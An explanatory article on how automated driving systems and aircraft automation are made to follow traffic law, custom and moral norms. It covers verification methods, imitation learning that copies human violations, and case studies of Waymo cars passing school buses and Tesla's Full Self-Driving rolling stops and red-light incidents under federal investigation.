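# Making autonomous vehicles and aircraft follow human ethics, law and rules of conduct

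## What it means for a vehicle or aircraft to follow human norms

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver, within set limits such as one city, certain roads or fair weather. Aircraft automation is much older and now ranges from autopilots and collision-avoidance equipment to aircraft that fly a route with nobody on board. Both operate among people who expect drivers and pilots to behave in certain ways. Some of these expectations are laws, others are habits that road users and pilots pick up from one another, and a few concern right and wrong in situations that no law or habit covers. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have worked on how to get software to meet these expectations and how to check that it does.

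### Law, custom and moral limits

Legal norms are the easiest to identify, because a legislature or regulator has written them down and somebody enforces them. For example, a driver must stop at a red light. When two aircraft of the same kind converge at about the same height, the pilot who sees the other aircraft on the right must give way.

People follow customs even when no one enforces them. In many places drivers take turns when two lanes merge into one, although no statute requires it. Pilots at small American airfields without a control tower announce their positions on a shared radio frequency, a practice that the Federal Aviation Administration recommends but mostly does not require.

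The remaining norms are moral limits on the harm or risk that one person may impose on another where neither law nor custom gives an answer. They include limits on how much danger a car may create for a cyclist to save its passenger two minutes. Similarly, a pilot whose engine fails over a town may have to choose between a landing place that is safer for the people on board and one that is safer for the people on the ground.

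These norms can conflict in ordinary circumstances. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 specialists about one such case. An automated car taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines prohibit crossing, but the opposite lane is empty. By law the car must stay behind, though many human drivers would probably go round. Neither the law nor what drivers usually do settles how to weigh the cyclist's safety against the passenger's hurry. The specialists consistently put safety first, and they were flexible about the line when obeying it strictly would defeat something more important. The researchers recruited the specialists through professional contacts and referrals, and twelve were academics, so their answers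 may not match what the public would accept.

*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey of ways to build traffic law into driving software, gives the example of a four-way stop, where law and custom also conflict. Human drivers edge forward to show that they mean to go, which is sometimes an offence if done too early, but a car that never edges forward might wait indefinitely.

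Legislators know that rules can conflict and have left some room for exceptions. American flight rules allow the pilot in command to deviate from them as far as an emergency requires, and a driver who crosses a solid line to avoid a crash may be able to plead necessity in court. But the law leaves the person at the controls to judge what counts as an emergency, whereas a programmer has to specify it in advance.

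Even where the law is the only norm that applies, it may be too vague to program. Traffic codes require a "safe" or "sufficient" distance from the vehicle ahead. Manas and colleagues mention two ways to set that distance: a two-second interval, and the German rule of thumb of halving the speed in km/h and keeping that many metres away. At 100 km/h, the first gives about 56 metres and the second 50. These are close, but software must be given a specific number, and engineers have worked with legal experts to turn the phrase into a formula. "Due care" is harder to quantify. British law treats driving as careless when it falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver, a standard that contains no quantity. Air law has similar phrases. Under US rules, a pilot who must give way may not pass over, under or ahead of the other aircraft unless "well clear" of it, and the rule specifies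 no distance.

### How a driving system is built, and where a norm can enter

Most methods for making a car obey norms assume a system with separate stages. Perception software takes data from cameras, radar and laser scanners and works out where the lanes, signs, signals and other road users are. A prediction module estimates what those road users will do over the next few seconds. A planner then chooses a path and speed, and a controller turns that choice into steering, throttle and braking.

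Suppose a pedestrian at a zebra crossing wants to cross. The give-way rule belongs in the planner, but its effect depends on the earlier stages. If the perception system misses her, or the prediction module classes her as someone waiting for a friend, the planner will apply the rule correctly to inaccurate information and the car will drive on.

Norms also affect prediction. Manas and colleagues point out that many prediction models assume other people obey the law. A model trained on human driving will forecast a stop at a red light because nearly everyone in the data stops. Such forecasts are usually right, but they fail when somebody runs the light.

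An end-to-end system replaces most or all of these stages with one trained network that turns sensor data into driving commands or a path. This avoids errors that arise where hand-written modules connect. But the system may have no separate planner where an engineer could write a rule, and no list of detected objects for an investigator to inspect afterwards.

The most direct way to add a norm to a staged system is to write a constraint by hand. The planner then discards every path on which the speed exceeds the limit or the gap *d* falls below a minimum *d*<sub>min</sub>. Constraints can also rule out whole manoeuvres, such as overtaking in a no-passing zone. They become a problem when a broken-down lorry blocks the lane next to a solid line, because every path forward violates a constraint and the car can only wait.

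A cost to be minimised avoids this deadlock by giving the violation a price. The planner might choose the path with the lowest value of

*J* = *w*<sub>1</sub> × travel time + *w*<sub>2</sub> × discomfort + *w*<sub>3</sub> × rule violation

where the last term measures how badly the path breaks the rule and the engineer sets the weights *w*. The car can now get round the lorry. However, the weights also fix an exchange rate between lawfulness and time. If *w*<sub>3</sub> is too low, a large enough saving of time will justify crossing the line when there is no lorry.

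A trained network can learn a norm from the driving it copies or from rewards that developers give it for obeying a rule. A separate component can also compare each proposed path with a rule and, if the path fails, reject it or brake. This check works on both end-to-end and staged systems, but it needs its own reliable information about the scene, and rejecting a bad path does not by itself produce a good one.

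### Stated and learned norms

A stated norm is a rule written down in law, a code of conduct or a design document. A learned norm is a pattern that a system has picked up from data and that nobody wrote down, such as the gap drivers usually leave on a motorway. Engineers normally use constraints, cost functions and output checks to implement stated norms, while systems acquire learned norms by copying human drivers. The two agree for much of ordinary driving. When they differ, it is usually because people do not drive as the rules require, or even as they themselves say drivers should.

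The Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* reports that, in free-flowing traffic in 2024, 43% of car drivers exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads and 44% on motorways, but only 9% on single carriageways with the national speed limit. The department measures speeds away from junctions, sharp bends and speed cameras, and cautions against reading the figures as rates for the whole network.

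American surveys show that some drivers do things they say are unacceptable or dangerous. In one survey reported by Claims Journal (2015), 73% of drivers called running a red light completely unacceptable, but 36% admitted to having done it in the previous month. In more recent figures from AAA Northeast, a motoring club, 94% of respondents considered texting or emailing at the wheel very or extremely dangerous, but 28% had texted while driving.

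Many drivers seem to choose their speed by custom instead of by law. *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026) found that about half of American drivers reported driving at similar speeds to others, and another 19% reported driving faster. The head of the foundation behind that survey, quoted in AASHTO Journal's *AAA Study Details ‘Growing Acceptance’ of Speeding*, worries about people taking their cues from surrounding traffic and ignoring the posted limit. A network that reproduced such drivers exactly would get a perfect score on any measure of similarity to human driving, but it would also speed about as often as they do.

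NAVSIM, a public benchmark for driving software, is an example of how this can happen. It scores a planned path on matters such as traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced its second version, which ignores any violation that the human driver in the recording also committed. There are sensible reasons for this: a human who briefly enters the opposite lane to get round an obstacle has driven acceptably, and some recorded violations are only labelling errors.

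The same rule causes problems when developers use it to write training labels. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined this practice in one released system, whose label generator scores 16,384 candidate paths for each scene. In 12,576 of 103,288 scenes, about 12%, the human driver failed at least one check, and the generator then marked every candidate as passing that check. Most of these failures concerned lane keeping, and in the median scene affected by them, 14,391 candidates had failed the check before the generator marked them as passing. The human had failed the traffic-light check in 2,156 scenes. Some of the human failures will be label noise or justified manoeuvres, so the 12% figure does not measure how often drivers committed offences.

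The altered labels seem to have affected what the network learned. Guo and colleagues measured how well it ranked lane-keeping paths above lane-departing ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.71 on new scenes where the human had failed the check and 0.98 on comparable scenes where the human had passed. After a short period of further training, it scored 0.11 to 0.13 higher on the affected scenes when trained with the original labels than with the altered ones. That would account for part of the gap, and the rest may be because those scenes are harder.

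Imitation can also miss a rule that rarely applies in the driving data. *RedLight-VLA* (2026), a paper on teaching driving networks to attend to traffic lights, describes driving logs in which most frames show smooth lane keeping at nearly constant speed. A network can match nearly all of such a log while learning very little about when to stop.

In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) used simulation to train a network to copy an expert driver and to test it on three encoded parts of the UK Highway Code: safe speed, following distance, and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. The network passed 92.9% of the checks overall but none of the give-way checks, which evidently came up too rarely to lower the average much. On icy roads it met the speed rule only 43.6% of the time, which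 the researchers attribute to demonstrations that did not always follow the rules.

Dagda and colleagues then trained the network further, using a logic program that scored each candidate action +1 for every applicable rule it satisfied and −1 for every one it broke. A penalty for departing from the expert's action kept the driving close to the original. The best version passed 97.6% of the checks overall and all the give-way checks, but following distance improved only slightly. The expert was a scripted agent, so the experiment provides no evidence about human misconduct. The same rule program supplied both the reward and the final score, and they tested the network on stored simulator images, where its choices could not change what happened next. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a network trained only by imitation can get a respectable average score without learning one of the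 rules at all.

A stated norm can be partly learned from what drivers do. One group covered in the survey by Manas and colleagues analysed hundreds of recorded lane changes to decide how much sideways movement counts as interfering with another driver, then put the resulting threshold into a written rule. Courts arguably also judge reasonableness by what people do. With this approach, a bad habit can become part of the rule if it is common enough.

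### What each kind of verification can establish

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a stated property. It requires writing the norm in a formal language, often a temporal logic, which can express timing such as "always" and "within three seconds". Researchers have written several traffic rules in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs step by step, and verified safe-distance keeping. Such a proof covers every case in the model, including those no tester would have thought of. However, it depends on the model's assumptions, such as how hard the car in front can brake, and it cannot show that the cameras detected that car.

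Model checking is a type of formal verification that searches every state a model can reach. When a property fails, the search can return the sequence of events that led to the failure, which is useful to engineers. Large models can have too many states to search. Ten yes-or-no facts about a scene have 1,024 combinations and thirty have more than a billion, so model checkers work on simplified versions of a planner and its surroundings.

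A run-time monitor checks a system's behaviour against a rule while the system operates in real conditions. It leaves a record for investigators, but its findings cover only the trips it monitored and depend on accurate sensors. It may also detect a violation too late to prevent it.

Simulation lets developers repeat rare and dangerous situations. In a closed-loop simulation, the car's actions change what it meets next, so small errors can build up as they would on the road. An open-loop test compares the planned path with a recorded drive, and the car never drifts from the recording. Cao and colleagues compared scores for 83 planners and found that distance from the human driver's recorded path had almost no relation to closed-loop performance. Their own method, which adds artificial views from places the car might have drifted to, accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop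 scores, against 70% for the best open-loop method. Closeness to a human path is therefore a weak guide to competent driving, let alone lawful driving. Closed-loop simulation is also limited, because simulated pedestrians do only what their programmers thought of.

Road statistics avoid that gap but need enormous distances. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the chance *R* of getting through any one mile without a death is 1 − 0.0000000109. The chance of getting through *n* miles is *R*<sup>*n*</sup>. To have 95% confidence, *n* must be large enough that a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

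*R*<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(*R*) ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. A thousand would need only about 15 months, but by then the public would already have been sharing the road with them. The required mileage is also a minimum, because a single death along the way raises it to roughly 435 million miles on the same formula. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles if that rate were close to the human one.

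Deaths are also a poor measure of how well a vehicle follows norms. A car can break a rule many times before anyone is hurt, as driverless cars have done by passing stopped school buses, and a record of zero deaths would not reveal this. Counts of violations accumulate much faster, but only if someone records the violations and people agree on what qualifies as one.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It can combine all of these methods, such as a proof for the planner, test results for perception, and a monitor for situations outside the proof's assumptions. It can also include an argument that the vehicle breaks a law only when a more important rule requires it. Its strength depends on whether the parts fit together, and a reviewer also has to look for hazards missing from the case.

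### How aviation differs

Aviation has fewer and stricter rules of conduct than driving, and air traffic controllers settle many conflicts by direct instruction. Airline crews train for emergencies and take regular tests throughout their careers, while most motorists take one test in their lives. An airliner also cannot carry passengers until an authority such as the Federal Aviation Administration has certified its design, including its software, whereas American car makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. Fatal airline accidents are so rare that no manufacturer could fly enough test hours to prove a new design safe by statistics, so regulators rely heavily on analysis of the design and of how engineers developed it. Unmanned aircraft are harder to fit into this system because it has always depended on a trained crew on board to use judgement in situations the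 rules don't cover.

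## Driverless cars that passed stopped school buses, 2025–2026

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. During the 2025–26 school year its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo traced some of these violations to a conflict between two instructions in its software. Others had different causes, and federal investigators were still examining them in November 2026.

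Every American state requires drivers to stop for school buses. In Texas, where Waymo's cars committed most of the known violations, the state Transportation Code's *Passing a School Bus; Offense* requires drivers coming from either direction to stop before they reach a school bus that is flashing its signals for students. They may not go on until the bus moves off, the bus driver signals them to proceed or the bus's signals stop flashing. Drivers need not stop if the bus is on a physically separate roadway. The law makes no exception for a driver who thinks waiting will hold up the bus.

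### How a changed prediction overrode the duty to wait

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The company had programmed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The cars also had to stay still for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm (a hinged stop sign on the side of the bus) extended. According to Waymo, the instruction about priority vehicles did not cause this problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025, which the company deployed widely in mid-September.

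That release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After the change, a car could stop, or begin to stop, for a school bus with its lights flashing, and the software could then classify the car as possibly blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. In that case, the instruction not to block priority vehicles overrode the instruction to wait, and the car drove on while the bus still had its signals on.

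Waymo does not explain in the filing which predictions changed. The software may have predicted more often that a stationary bus was about to pull out, in which case a car waiting close by would count as an obstruction. Whichever predictions changed, the conclusion that the car was obstructing the bus was nearly always false, because a bus that is loading children is not trying to move and a car that waits for it causes no delay.

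Both instructions were reasonable. If a driverless taxi meets a school bus on a narrow street and doesn't move, it can strand the children on board. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes another software change made for a similar reason. Because drivers should not obstruct traffic, Waymo's cars now cross a double line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. The Texas statute lets the bus driver decide whether to wave on a waiting car that is in the way. The bus driver can see the children and knows when the bus will leave, whereas Waymo's software made the decision from a forecast.

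The remedy changed the priority of the two instructions, so that getting out of another vehicle's way no longer takes precedence over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo does not mention restoring the old predictions, but with the right priorities it would not have needed to, because the car would have to wait even if a prediction was wrong. Some engineers write such priorities down in what they call a rulebook.

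The wrong order was probably in the software before August but did no harm because the old predictions rarely made the two instructions conflict. If so, testing the planner with the old predictions would not have revealed the fault. Waymo found it from events on the road. Model checking might have found it in advance if engineers had checked whether a car could ever pass a bus with active signals and had let the predictions take any value.

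### Why Waymo and the Austin schools counted differently

Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. The company's own monitoring detected this, and nobody issued a citation. A Waymo car also passed a school bus in Atlanta that day, although the descriptions differ enough that these may be separate events. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the Atlanta car stopped at a side street, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened investigation PE25013 on 17 October after seeing a media report of the Atlanta event. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought earlier cases were likely.

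Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October a company safety committee approved an update outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 24 November NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked by email whether Waymo planned to file a recall for the fix (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed one on 10 December for 3,067 driving systems. All of them already had the update, so the recall put the fault on the public record without changing the cars.

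In its recall report, Waymo told NHTSA about 12 citations it linked to the fault, all for events between 25 September and 14 November. The Austin Independent School District had counted 19 violations in that city alone over roughly the same period, and it added a 20th on 1 December.

The district and Waymo counted different things. The district counted every case in which video showed a Waymo car illegally passing one of its buses. According to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, the district's 19 cases run from 19 August, the first day of school, which was about a month before the faulty release was in wide use. Waymo counted only citations that it attributed to this one fault, but did not limit its count to Austin. Its count excludes the 22 September case, which led to no citation.

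*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted six violations since May. That count began three months before the release, so some of the violations probably had another cause as well.

NHTSA defined the problem more broadly than Waymo did. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, the agency asked about any time a car passed a school bus with its stop arm out, whatever the reason, and about buses that were only preparing to load or had nearly finished. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate a violation rate.

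Austin ISD complained in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter dated 20 November, that five of the 19 violations had come after Waymo wrote on 5 November to say that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., when school buses were running, until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

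Those five violations are weaker evidence against the fix than the district suggested. The last of the 19 violations happened on 14 November, but Waymo did not finish installing the update until 17 November, so some or all of the five cars may still have been running the old software.

The 1 December violation is harder to explain that way. Two weeks after the installation was complete, a Waymo car passed a bus that had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute, according to a district statement in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. Waymo's safety board decided on the recall the next day, but the company did not include this event among its 12 citations. Presumably, it had attributed the event to another cause or had not yet identified the cause.

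Waymo refused to suspend its service during school hours. The district's police chief told CNN that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment" (Wilkins, 2025, *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses Isn't Working*). The district and Waymo still cooperated on a four-hour test, using seven district buses and two Waymo cars. A district official told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

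On 19 December, one car seems never to have stopped. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes video of it slowing down while an adult and a child crossed in front of it. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district's count had reached 23 by late January 2026.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

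A violation on 12 January 2026 came about differently. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot enforce rules. At about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and a left-turn lane. Under the Texas Transportation Code, a turn lane alone does not divide a street into separate roadways, so traffic in both directions had to stop.

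The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car, still stationary, sent a question to remote assistance, a service whose staff advise driverless cars from elsewhere but don't drive them: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the eastbound lane. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and there was no crash.

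In the fault behind the recall, the software yielded to the school bus but then wrongly prioritized getting out of the way. On East Oltorf Street, the car waited until a person incorrectly told it that the bus had no active signals. The order of its instructions made no difference, because a car may pass a school bus that has no active signals. The November update therefore could not have prevented this violation.

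The NTSB has not explained why the agent gave that answer. The cars driving past may have made it look as though the signals were off, but that is a guess.

A formal proof about the planner would not have helped either, because the planner was working from a false answer. A useful safeguard would have to guard against such answers. A wrong "No" is more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it sends the car past children who may be crossing instead of making it wait briefly. Waymo could require two agents to agree before the car moves, or keep the car still until its own sensors show that the stop arms have retracted. Nearly six weeks before this event, NHTSA had asked the company what criteria its software and remote assistants used to decide that a car could pass a stopped school bus.

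### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the recall remedy was adequate. Reuters reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA closed PE25013 and will now try to establish what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026.

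It is hard to conclude much from either statement. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a report based on the agency's opening document, notes that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential and that a query is not a finding that the fix failed. The rate of incidents could also have fallen even if most of them came after the fix, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the period since then is much longer.

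The school districts' totals differed from NHTSA's. Austin and Atlanta had together counted 32 violations by late January, at least 25 of them before the fix was complete. NHTSA probably has later reports or ones the districts did not include.

Waymo's figure is also incomplete, because a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it, usually with a camera on the bus, and the authorities act on the recording. Schools are closed for much of the summer, too. Even so, Austin was recording more than one violation a week in the autumn of 2025, so several months of term without a citation would be a considerable improvement.

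The later incidents may not share one cause. A person gave the car on East Oltorf Street a wrong answer, the car of 19 December apparently never stopped, and later software releases may have introduced new faults. According to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, Waymo wants to discuss further how recall procedures should apply to software that a company keeps updating. The request is fair, because a recall certifies only that one fault has been repaired, while the district wanted to know whether the cars would stop.

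### Whether it is enough to do better than human drivers

Waymo has defended itself partly by comparing its cars with human drivers. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in a statement to KSAT that the November update had improved performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers" (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses*, 2025). He gave no figures for school buses, and the company's published figures concern crashes. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), Waymo claims 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians, and two independent analyses support its view that the cars are safer than human drivers.

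The claim about school buses may well be true. Blad cites a survey-based estimate, from a national association of school transport directors, that American drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year. Americans drive a little over 3 trillion miles a year, so that is about one violation every 75,000 miles. At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's two million miles a week would commit more than 25 violations a week, while Austin counted 1.5 a week. The gap is wide, but the comparison is crude because Austin is only one of Waymo's cities, the cameras there film only the school district's own buses, and taxis do much of their driving when no school bus is out.

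If Waymo is right, it has a serious argument for refusing to stop operating during school hours. The law exists to protect children, and without the service some of Waymo's passengers would have travelled in cars driven by people, who might have passed more buses. Waymo also told NHTSA that its pedestrian-detecting sensors kept working while its cars passed the buses and that the fault caused no collisions.

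The absence of collisions in 23 events is weak evidence that the risk was low. Peña said in January that none of the Austin events had involved a collision, and the Waymo car that struck a child in Santa Monica that month was apparently not passing a bus. But even if each pass had carried a 12% risk of a collision, the chance of 23 passes without one would have been 0.88<sup>23</sup>, or about 5%. The real risk is surely far lower, given how well the cars detect people.

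A bigger problem is that the statute requires every driver to stop every time, and sets no acceptable rate of violations. A driver who passed a bus could not defend herself by showing that she stops more often than her neighbours do. Judging the cars by how often people pass buses replaces this rule with what human drivers usually do. By that standard, the Waymo car on East Oltorf Street did nothing wrong, because five human drivers passed the same bus. The NAVSIM benchmark similarly ignores a violation when the recorded human driver also committed it.

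Waymo knew about the fault from October and could also have chosen to keep its Austin cars parked for about eight hours on school days. No single decision could stop all human drivers from passing school buses, because they do so separately and often through inattention. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo chose to keep exposing children to a danger it could have avoided.

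A district police official quoted by The Texas Tribune (2026) said that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "The Waymos were not learning". A ticket cannot change software, but an update that works corrects every car at once. Until then, every car with the same software can repeat the same offence, so to the district the twenty tickets looked like repeat offences by one driver.

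Comparison with human drivers helps in deciding whether a city is safer with these cars than without them. Waymo does not seem to have treated that comparison as enough to meet the legal duty. When its safety board met on 2 December, it considered how often human drivers pass stopped school buses and still decided on a recall.

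## Driving learned from human drivers: Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Waymo's engineers could trace the fault behind the school-bus recall to two instructions with the wrong priorities. A network that learned to drive from recordings of human drivers may contain no such instruction. The carmaker Tesla sells a system called Full Self-Driving (FSD) that steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver supervises. Tesla's engineers deliberately programmed it to commit one kind of traffic violation, and drivers have since reported many other kinds that probably nobody programmed.

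### How copying drivers copies their violations

Imitation learning trains a network to reproduce drivers' actions, using recordings that pair a car's camera footage with what the driver did next. The network assigns a probability to each possible action, and training adjusts the network to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. This procedure does not distinguish legal actions from illegal ones.

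Suppose 100 recordings show drivers approaching a stop sign at an empty junction. Eighty roll through slowly and 20 stop. If the network gives rolling a probability *p*, the probability of the whole set of recordings is

*p*<sup>80</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup>

which is highest when *p* = 0.8. The network therefore learns exactly how common the habit is. If the car then always takes the most likely action, it will roll every time, and something that 80% of drivers did becomes something the whole fleet does. If the car instead picks an action at random according to the probabilities, it will roll four times in five. Some networks predict a single speed and learn to keep the average squared error small. If the rolling drivers crossed at 5 mph, such a network would cross at 4 mph, which none of the drivers did and which is still illegal.

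A car that copies human drivers by taking their most likely action also avoids their rare violations. If two drivers in 100 ran a red light, the car would stop. Such a car is therefore most likely to break the law where violations are normal, as speeding is on many roads.

A network can also break a law that the recorded drivers obeyed. When a light turns green, the cars in neighbouring lanes usually start moving too. A network might learn to start when they do, because their movement predicts the driver's next action almost as well as the light does. If only the next lane then gets a green arrow, the car will drive through a red light. Researchers call this causal confusion. More recordings of the same kind do little to fix it, because the other cars' movement is a reliable cue in nearly all of them.

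### The rolling stop that Tesla deleted

In October 2020 Tesla gave a small group of FSD testers a function called "rolling stop" that let a car cross an all-way stop, a junction where every approach has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for this. The driver had to enable the function, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. Visibility had to be good enough, and the car had to detect no relevant moving cars and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction. Every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

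This resembled a common habit, but it was a stated norm, because someone at Tesla had decided when a car could break the law and had written that down. The 5.6 mph limit is almost exactly 2.5 metres per second, which looks like a round number an engineer chose. Anyone who saw the list could object to any condition on it or to the whole idea.

Tesla met NHTSA officials on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the function, and decided on 20 January to recall 53,822 vehicles. The remedy was an update that disabled the function. In its notice to owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, Tesla says it issued the recall "proactively".

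Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues", as Insurance Journal (2022) reported. He had some grounds for saying so, since Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the function, and a car moving at 2.5 metres per second can stop within about half a metre once it brakes hard. But the function relied on the car to detect everybody nearby, and a full stop is most useful when a car or driver has missed someone, because it gives time for another look. The absence of crashes is also weak evidence, since few cars had the function at first.

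Removing the function did not end incomplete stops. In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the test version of FSD. According to Fortune (2023), the faults included driving straight from a turn-only lane, failing to stop completely, and not always following speed limits.

### The investigation of red-light and wrong-way driving

In version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, Tesla replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets with a single end-to-end network trained on millions of video clips, according to its release notes. Some hand-written limits may remain around the network.

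On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened investigation PE25012 into reports that FSD was breaking traffic law. Its opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers every Tesla equipped with FSD, an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. These include cars with older versions, and the document does not discuss how much of the software was learned. The agency had linked 58 incidents to FSD, 44 from complaints and 14 from media stories and manufacturers' mandatory crash reports. Fourteen of the 58 were crashes, which injured 23 people and killed nobody, although a separate NHTSA investigation of FSD in poor visibility includes a fatal crash.

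Eighteen complaints and one media story concerned cars that failed to stay stopped at a red light, failed to stop fully or misread the signal. In six more reports, a Tesla entered a junction on red and crashed into other vehicles. Four of these crashes caused injuries. At least some of these cars had apparently stopped completely before entering the junction. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to the agency that the fault was repeatable.

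NHTSA had almost as many reports of wrong-way driving: 18 complaints, two crash reports and two media stories. Drivers described cars that entered opposing lanes during or after a turn, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn into a road past wrong-way signs. There were also reports of cars going straight from turn-only lanes, one of the faults in the 2023 recall. Some complaints alleged several violations, so these figures overlap.

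The stop-sign example does not explain the red-light cases well. Few people stop at a red light and then drive through it, so a network that copied the most common action would wait. Causal confusion could make the car drive through, and so could mistaking another lane's signal for its own. NHTSA has not published a cause.

The agency understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem at Joppa, but it does not say how. If Tesla retrained the network on more clips from that junction, only tests at other junctions could show whether the car had become better at obeying red lights in general. The 2022 remedy was much easier to assess because Tesla had switched off a function whose operating conditions it could list.

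Tesla's main defence is that the driver is in charge. It classes FSD as Level 2 on the engineering society SAE's scale, which makes it driver assistance and not an ADS. Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to intervene. NHTSA agrees that the driver remains fully responsible, including for obeying traffic law, but it is examining whether FSD acts too unexpectedly for a driver to supervise it. A driver whose car has already stopped at a red light has little reason to keep a foot over the brake, and some complainants said the car gave no warning of what it was about to do.

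On 3 December NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. The request expressly included violations at railway crossings. For every alleged crash, NHTSA asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. It also asked how the system had classified the signals and signs, whether that classification was correct, and what the system planned to do. The answers could show whether a car had misclassified a light or had classified it correctly and driven on anyway. They may be less useful for an end-to-end network, because the part that identifies a red light for the driver's screen may not be the part that determines the car's path.

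Electrek (2026) counts 80 documented violations in the December reports, but these are allegations, and several may describe the same event. On 12 January 2026, Tesla told NHTSA that it still had 8,313 records to review by hand, at about 300 a day, according to The Irish Times' *Tesla reviewing 8,313 potential self-driving traffic violations* (2026). Those were records that might be relevant, so they were not a count of violations either. A driver who brakes in time may never report the event. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a rate without the number of miles driven with FSD engaged, which NHTSA also requested.

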